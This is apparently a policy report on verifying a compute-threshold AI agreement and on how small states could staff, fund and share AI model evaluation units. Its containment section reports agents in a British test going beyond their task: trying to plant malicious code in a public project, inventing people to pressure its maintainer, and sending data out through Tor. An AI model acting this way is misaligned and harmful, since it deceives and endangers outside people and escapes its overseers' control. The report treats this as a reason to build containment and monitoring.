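Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. Inspectors visit a site with 10,000 chips and find no activity records for 90 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and they assume that the chips did useful work at 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the site could have done

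10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

That is less than a third of the limit. Even at 100 percent use, the site could have done only about 7.8 × 10^25, so nobody could have hidden a full forbidden run in the gap at this chip speed.

A site with 50,000 chips and the same gap could have done about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent use. It would have reached the limit in 58 days. The gap therefore could hide a forbidden run, but the calculation doesn't show that one took place. The accused state could dispute each assumption behind it:

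| Assumption | Possible reply from the accused state | Result if the reply is true | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 chips were installed | 20,000 were still in storage | 9.3 × 10^25, below the limit | Inspectors with chip identifiers and delivery records |
| Each did 10^15 operations a second | The site ran them at 60 percent of that speed to avoid overheating | 9.3 × 10^25, below the limit | Hardware engineers who can test a sample |
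| They were 40 percent busy | 25 percent is normal for this site | 9.7 × 10^25, below the limit | People who have run large computing clusters |
| They ran for all 90 days | A power failure closed the site for 42 days | 8.3 × 10^25, below the limit | The electricity company |
| They were training one model | They were answering customers' questions | No forbidden run | Analysts with network records, or the site's staff |

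Any one of these replies, if true, would clear the site. The result is especially sensitive to the assumption about use, because it falls below the limit if use is under about 26 percent. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a cluster can run a given task as an unsolved research problem.

The accuser could point out in turn that many chips work about twice as fast when they calculate with less precise numbers. At that speed and 40 percent use, the 50,000 chips could have done 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and no single reply about a number in the table would be enough to clear the site. The agreement would have to state whether a less precise operation counts as a full one.

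The 10,000-chip site could still have been part of a violation. Four such sites with the same gap could together have exceeded the limit. A developer that had openly trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations could also have used the gap to push that model just over the limit. To catch violations split into smaller pieces, Baker and colleagues suggest checking for amounts of computation well below the limit, such as half of it.

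A lower limit would make the gap much more serious. Scher and colleagues propose a ban at 10^24 operations, which 10,000 chips could reach in less than three days. Inspectors would then need almost unbroken records, and a power failure that interrupted those records for three days could start an international dispute.

Much of the knowledge needed to follow this argument exists outside frontier labs. A national weather service may have staff who run a supercomputer and know how often it stands idle, and any electricity company can interpret a site's power bill. If each chip and its cooling used one kilowatt, the 50,000-chip site would have consumed about 108 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days of full operation. A bill for much less would support the claim of a power failure. A bill for about that amount would show that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a model or serving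 customers. To find that out, someone has to see the network records or persuade an employee to talk, and an outside expert can do neither without the right of access.

The agreement could simplify the dispute by treating missing records as a violation in themselves. Inspectors would then have to prove only that the records were missing. Similarly, under nuclear safeguards, a state's refusal to cooperate can count against it. But this rule would also punish an honest operator whose storage failed, so members would still have to decide how severe the penalty should be.

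### Does every state need experts of its own?

Some of the argument so far suggests that a state needs absorptive capacity to take part in verification at all, and the 50,000-chip site is the strongest example. An honest inspectorate could report only that the gap was long enough to hide a forbidden run, that the owner blamed a power failure, and that the electricity records were incomplete. Members would then have to vote on sanctions. A government with nobody able to explain why 25 and 40 percent use lead to opposite answers would probably vote with its most powerful ally, adding nothing to the judgement.

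However, following that explanation takes far less skill than producing it. An agreement that required every member to have its own AI chip specialists would exclude most states or start years late. Experts also don't decide how governments vote. The United States went to war with Iraq even though it had plenty of people who could follow the inspectors' findings on Iraq's aluminium tubes.

Others would leave the technical judgement to a trusted inspectorate. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes and monitor how states regulate their developers. The need for secrecy is a strong argument for such a body, because developers and their governments might give a few dozen vetted inspectors access to a frontier model's training code but would not give it to delegations from 193 countries.

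States would have to trust an international inspectorate before it could check compliance for them. Many of its staff would have to come from the industry they inspect, and from the few countries that have one. If a secure computer shows member states only that a model passed, they can't check the reasoning, and a government that dislikes the result can dismiss it as biased. The United States and China might not accept even a neutral inspectorate. Trump said in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

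A third proposal is for groups of states to share analysts. Ten governments could together afford a small team that none of them could staff alone. The team could question the inspectors, redo the calculation and explain the result to each government. It would also give the world a second opinion from outside the two countries that build most frontier models. The proposal fits the role that Schwab and colleagues see for middle powers, which can't by themselves write treaties that bind frontier labs but can build the systems that make such treaties work.

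Shared analysts could still fail when they are most needed. If half of the ten governments depended on the accused state for trade or defence, they might ignore the team's report or press the team to soften it. The accused state could also refuse to let the team see confidential evidence. Publishing the team's calculations and letting each government cast its own vote would reduce the pressure on the analysts, but would not give them access to that evidence. Each government would also still need its own staff to use the report, as states that share aviation inspectors do.

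Finding a violation takes chip registers, sensors, access to sites, informants and a skilled team to put the evidence together. That team would find the same violations even if 150 member states had no AI experts, so verification does not technically require expertise in every state. The lack of devices to record what the chips did is currently a much more serious problem, and most states could do little to supply them.

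Getting states to accept a finding is a political problem that expertise can only partly solve. A government is more likely to believe an accusation if several teams with different loyalties have reached the same conclusion, if the accused has had a chance to reply, and if the rules fixed the penalty before anyone knew who would face it. Local experts help a government tell a serious reply from an evasive one, but they can't make it act against an ally.

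Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust, as long as each side is confident that the other is also constrained. U.S. and Chinese intelligence agencies could provide much of that confidence to their own governments. Other states would have to worry that both powers might know about a violation and agree to overlook it, perhaps because each has a gap of its own to explain. An inspectorate that answered only to those two governments would have little reason to object, but analysts who worked for other states might object if the agreement gave them access to the records.

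## What is the least a country needs at home?

Governments can get evidence about AI models from developers, foreign testing institutes and perhaps one day international inspectors, but each government needs somebody who can use that evidence. How many people this takes depends on whether the government wants only to question other people's evaluations, to test models already on sale as well, or to test models before their release.

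### Three sizes of team

The table calls the teams for these purposes a reading unit, a testing unit and a full institute.

| | Reading unit | Testing unit | Full institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and specialist staff | 5 (estimate) | 15 (estimate) | 30 to over 100 (Britain, May 2024 and 2026) |
| Roles | Head with policy experience, statistician, evaluator, security engineer, lawyer or auditor | The same five, plus engineers, test designers, language specialists and experts on national systems | Research teams for each major risk, with their own security and engineering staff |
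| Tools | Published reports, and free software for practice | Free software, tests in local languages, copies of national systems | Purpose-built tests, practice networks and large-scale computing |
| Access | Ordinary accounts | Ordinary accounts and downloaded open-weight models | Unreleased models, some with safeguards off |
| Security | Protected storage for confidential reports | An isolated test network that somebody watches | Vetted staff and defences against foreign spies |
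| Decisions it can support | Whether to believe a safety claim, and what to demand from suppliers and banks | Whether a released model suits a particular national use | Warnings before release, and advice to developers on safeguards |
| Yearly cost | About $0.9 million (estimate) | About $3.8 million (estimate) | About $88 million (Britain, 2026) |

The size given for a full institute is based on Britain's AI Security Institute. By February 2024, three months after its founding, it had taken on 23 new researchers and begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 researchers. Thirty people might not be enough today, because models can now carry out long attacks that are harder to test and contain.

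The testing unit is about half the size of the British team in May 2024. The reading unit has one person for each of the main skills needed to interpret an evaluation report. Both sizes are judgements. A country whose central bank already employs good statisticians could manage with fewer new staff.

A reading unit could tell the finance ministry described in the first section which of the developer's claims outsiders have checked, and draft the ministry's questions to the company. It could also recommend that banks run the model only on isolated copies of their code, which would be sensible even if the safety claim is wrong. A testing unit could also run the planted-flaw test on a copy of an old payments program, but it could not switch off a closed model's safeguards.

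*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the scores a model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers the trained parameters, the model's design, its training data and the records of its development. The two smaller teams would have only black-box access to closed models. Even Britain's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

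Deeper access to a model brings more security risks. Hurel and colleagues list seven, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the work has ended. Their study, which Google supported, covers independent evaluators rather than government bodies, but a ministry's copy of a model would presumably be just as attractive to spies. A small country should build a secure facility before it asks for an unreleased model, because it will have to protect the model.

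### A budget for the two smaller teams

| Yearly cost | Reading unit | Testing unit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, at $150,000 each | $750,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Model use | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Rented computing | $6,000 | $384,000 |
| Secure facilities | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Translators, graders and outside experts | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Training and travel | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $926,000 | $3,784,000 |

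These figures are estimates. The computing line uses the Google rental rates that Dias reports. The reading unit rents the cheapest processors all year at $500 a month, and the testing unit rents the most powerful ones for six months at $64,000 a month. The $150,000 per person includes pension, taxes and office costs. If a country could hire good people for half that, the reading unit would cost $551,000.

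Staff cost much more than model use. If the testing unit gives a model 100 tasks and runs each ten times, using two million tokens a run, the round takes two billion tokens. At $10 per million, that costs $20,000, less than two months of one employee's time. The reading unit's budget covers one such round a year so that its staff can practise.

Long cyber tests are far more expensive. The British institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its practice networks. At the same price per token, an attempt of that length would cost $1,000. Running all 100 tasks ten times at that length would cost $1 million, more than a quarter of the testing unit's budget. The $400,000 in the table would pay for ten ordinary rounds and 200 long attempts.

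A small unit will therefore be tempted to run short tests, which can make a model look weaker than it is. The institute warned about this in July, adding that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute's free optstop tool can reduce wasted spending by continuing a test where the results are still uncertain and stopping it where they have settled. If a model fails a $20,000 test, the unit should still tell ministers the test's budget, because the model might have passed with a larger one.

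The reading unit would cost about 1% of the British institute's yearly funding, and the testing unit about 4%. India's initial allocation of roughly $2 million for AI trust and safety would pay for two reading units, or cover about half the cost of one testing unit.

### What free software saves

The British AI Security Institute's Inspect software automates much of the routine work of an evaluation. It gives a model tasks, lets it use tools, scores the results and keeps a detailed log. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden scheming, abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo said Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build. The institute is promoting its own product, but METR also builds on Inspect.

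The playbook, published in June 2026, explains the systems that support a test. It covers how to isolate agents, record and limit the use of developers' models, give researchers the computers and data they need, and host the largest open-weight models. The institute spent two years building these systems. If the software and the playbook meant that a testing unit needed three fewer engineers in its first year, the unit would save $450,000.

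Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers free software called Project Moonshot, which automates parts of testing. Its catalogue sorts evaluations by what they measure, from legal knowledge to the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a new unit can see which evaluations exist before designing its own. In 2025 the foundation and a Singaporean government agency paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 testing specialists. Dias reports that the pilot showed the value of testing complete products, because the results depended heavily on how people would use them.

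Free software saves engineering time, but staff still have to do most of the work of translating questions, reading transcripts and checking an automated grader against native speakers' judgments. It also can't provide a realistic copy of a country's payments system. The ready-made tests are public, so models may have been trained on them. A new unit could use these tests to learn the work, then focus on writing tests that nobody else will.

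### Keeping agents inside the test

A unit that tests agents needs containment, the barriers that stop an agent from affecting anything outside the test. In the British incident of July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it.

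The agents used internet access that the AI Security Institute had deliberately given them so that they could download tools; they did not break out of its test machines. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the security team noticed only on 28 July, when its general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour.

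If agents could act for up to three days before the best-funded testers noticed, a team of fifteen should keep agents off the internet unless a test requires access. It can copy the necessary tools into the test network beforehand. A closed model still has to exchange text with the developer's servers, so the network needs one outgoing connection that carries nothing else. Someone with the authority to stop a run has to watch each one and know whom to call if an agent reaches a real system. The testing unit would spend much of its $400,000 for secure facilities on these precautions.

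Testing through an ordinary account is somewhat safer because the developer's filters stay on, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A reading unit should practise on question-and-answer tests rather than tests of agents.

### What countries can share

Medicines regulators have a well-established way of using each other's work, which the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance calls reliance. A regulator gives significant weight to another authority's assessment when making its own decision, but remains independent and accountable for that decision. The guidance distinguishes reliance from recognition, in which a regulator accepts another authority's decision.

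Suppose a company wants to sell a malaria drug in a small country after a larger regulator has approved it. The small country's regulator checks that the drug is the same product, reads the larger regulator's assessment instead of repeating the review of the clinical trials, and considers local matters such as whether the tablets will survive the heat in rural clinics.

A reading unit could treat a British test report similarly. It would check that banks are buying the version the British tested, read the report, and consider how the country's payments system differs from the simulated targets. But a medicines regulator judges a drug against detailed standards before approving or rejecting it, whereas a British test report is not an approval. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times, so a government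 relying on its reports may lack the details it needs to judge the main findings.

Several governments could share a testing unit as a regional centre. If ten countries split the cost equally, each would pay about $380,000 a year for the unit in the budget. This would work best for neighbours that share languages or banking software, because one test would then serve several of them. As in regional aviation bodies, each member would remain responsible for its own decisions and would need staff who could use the centre's findings.

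Such a centre could run into political trouble. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists testing among the things countries outside the United States and China could pool. It also describes a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft says membership of the American-led AI supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which reported the draft in August, could not establish whether the department would send it. The wording is vague enough to make a cautious government hesitate over a testing centre, even though such a centre would hardly duplicate a supply-chain agreement.

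Secondments, in which one institute lends staff to another, are a cheaper way to learn. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to exchange experts and share access to models. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia covers research findings and good practice in evaluation. A unit of five that sends one person to London for six months loses a fifth of its staff for that time but gains practical experience.

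The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, could provide tests that richer countries have neglected. Its founders are research and civil society organisations, including Digital Futures Lab in India and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects planned for its first year:

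- tests of AI models in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, with a study of effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained why translation alone isn't enough. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as she has "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. A ministry in Malawi could use a test that catches such mistakes without having designed it.

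The network does not claim to test unreleased models, and its members can't compel a developer to do anything. The Masakhane African Language Hub, whose director spoke at the launch, works on only about 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, one of the founding institutions, warned that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time and needed to coordinate. A small ministry could easily spend more time attending the networks' meetings than using their results.

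In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to summarise existing research on AI, including its risks, in a yearly report. The report could save every reading unit from reviewing the same literature, and a government that distrusts both Washington and Beijing may find it easier to accept. But the panel does not test models or tell governments what to do, and a yearly report will usually come too late for a decision about a model released last month.

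### What has to stay at home

A regional centre can test a copy of the payments program, but someone in the country has to provide the copy and explain what happens on the day pensions are paid. The people who know this often work for the banks or a single software supplier rather than the government. A reading unit should identify these people before it needs them, and the banking supervisor may have to order their employers to cooperate.

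Governments also have to judge for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A foreign evaluator can measure a tool's error rate, but the government is accountable to the people affected, and the same rate can be tolerable in one use and dangerous in another. A shop may accept a chatbot that gives one customer in fifty a wrong answer, but a hospital probably would not accept a tool that misses one serious illness in fifty, unless its doctors miss more without it.

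The government remains responsible for its decisions even if every outside expert gave the same advice, as a nuclear regulator does when it acts as an intelligent customer. A finance ministry, for example, should record which evidence it relied on, what it could not establish, and which official approved the decision. If a bank then fails, investigators can see whether the ministry received bad advice or ignored good advice.

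### Pay, turnover and very small states

A reading unit can avoid most of the competition for frontier researchers because it needs people who can question an evaluation, and many of them now work as auditors, statisticians or security engineers. Banks and telephone companies also want these people, but they don't offer the multimillion-dollar packages that some British evaluators gave up. Putting the unit in the central bank could also help it recruit, since many central banks pay more than ministries.

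Conflict-of-interest rules can cost recruits more than lost salary. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. According to The New York Times, the company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. A country should still require such sales, because people would have good reason to doubt an evaluator who passed a model while owning shares in the company that made it.

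Even a well-paid unit will lose staff. Suppose each specialist has a one in five chance of leaving in any year. A country with a single AI adviser has about an even chance of losing that person within three years. A unit of five will probably lose at least one person in any given year, but if they leave independently, the chance of losing all five in the same year is about one in 3,000. The remaining staff can train a replacement if they have kept good records.

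A unit also needs colleagues elsewhere in government who can understand its advice. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, has trained Indonesian officials in a two-day course for heads of directorates and a four-day course for senior managers who carry out AI policy. Four days may be enough to teach a bank supervisor when to ask an evaluator for help, though it won't qualify them to do evaluations themselves.

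Even a reading unit may be too expensive for a state of 100,000 people, but six such states could share one for about $154,000 each. Each state would still need at least two officials who spend part of their time on AI, perhaps in the central bank and the cybersecurity agency, so that one is available if the other resigns or is on holiday. They would read the unit's advice, explain local systems to its staff, and make sure that warnings reach the right minister.

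If a country can't test a product, Dias suggests that it check the supplier's organisation and the expertise of its staff. An official can ask, for instance, whether the supplier has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI risks. A certificate shows that the company has procedures, but it reveals little about what a particular model can do. A very small state might also buy AI through a larger neighbour's contract and so get the neighbour's price and safety conditions.

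### Informed dependence

Chatham House calls it "informed dependence" when a country chooses to depend on American or Chinese AI but understands the terms, puts them in writing, monitors the risks and keeps a way out. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which offered the United States capital and energy and received access to advanced models in return.

This policy still requires expertise at home. Chatham House's conditions include enough domestic technical capacity "to integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign AI systems". A reading unit could help negotiate the contract, but monitoring how a model changes after an update would require something closer to a testing unit.

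A written agreement on access would also need the US government's signature, because a promise from Anthropic alone would not have helped its customers during the American export controls of June. Even then, the United States might break the agreement in a crisis. A country can prepare for that by checking once a year that its banks could switch to another model. Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback, and a testing unit could compare these with the banks' usual model in advance.

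Countries with strong technical skills, such as Japan and Singapore, can spread their purchases among several suppliers, which Chatham House calls hedging. This makes them less vulnerable to any one government but gives them more models to evaluate and more systems to connect. A country that can barely staff a reading unit would probably do better with one main supplier and a tested fallback.

### A jointly built frontier model

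*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries outside the United States and China build a frontier model together. It argues that a partnership could reach the frontier and guarantee its members access. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries, although the figure includes people who moved to the United States and might not want to leave.

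The economic argument for building a model jointly is that developers pay for training once, however many people later use the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter article about the blueprint, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. It suggests that countries could share the cost of training and then each run the model themselves, and cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as successful precedents.

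Cost estimates depend on how much of the work they include. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and that the computing cluster for it will cost $20.6 billion. Anton Leicht told the podcast host Tom Reed in June that a project able to keep up with the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. He included the talent, funding and computing for a whole programme, which probably explains most of the difference. He called the figure an educated guess and expects it to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

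Leicht thinks the project would need around three million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the G7 countries other than the United States had the computing power of about 79,000 older H100 chips in October 2025. Even if a Blackwell were no faster than an H100, the project would need about 38 times that computing power. In the blueprint, five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 chips, were expected to help by 2027. But the European Commission only opened the tender for them on 30 July 2026, according to Brookings, so 2027 looks optimistic.

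The United States could also block the project by refusing to export the chips or by restricting the American coding agents the project's engineers would want to use. Leicht considers a joint model the only sure protection for countries that believe access to the frontier will be decisive, but he thinks it probably won't happen because no treasury would readily pay for it.

A joint model would not replace national evaluators, because banks in the partner countries would still want American and Chinese models, and criminals would use them. A reading unit in each of the 193 UN member states would cost about $180 million a year in total, while Leicht's project would cost an average of $125 billion a year. If the partnership built its model, each partner country's bank supervisor would have to judge a product that its own government partly owned, and would need evaluators who did not work for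 the project.
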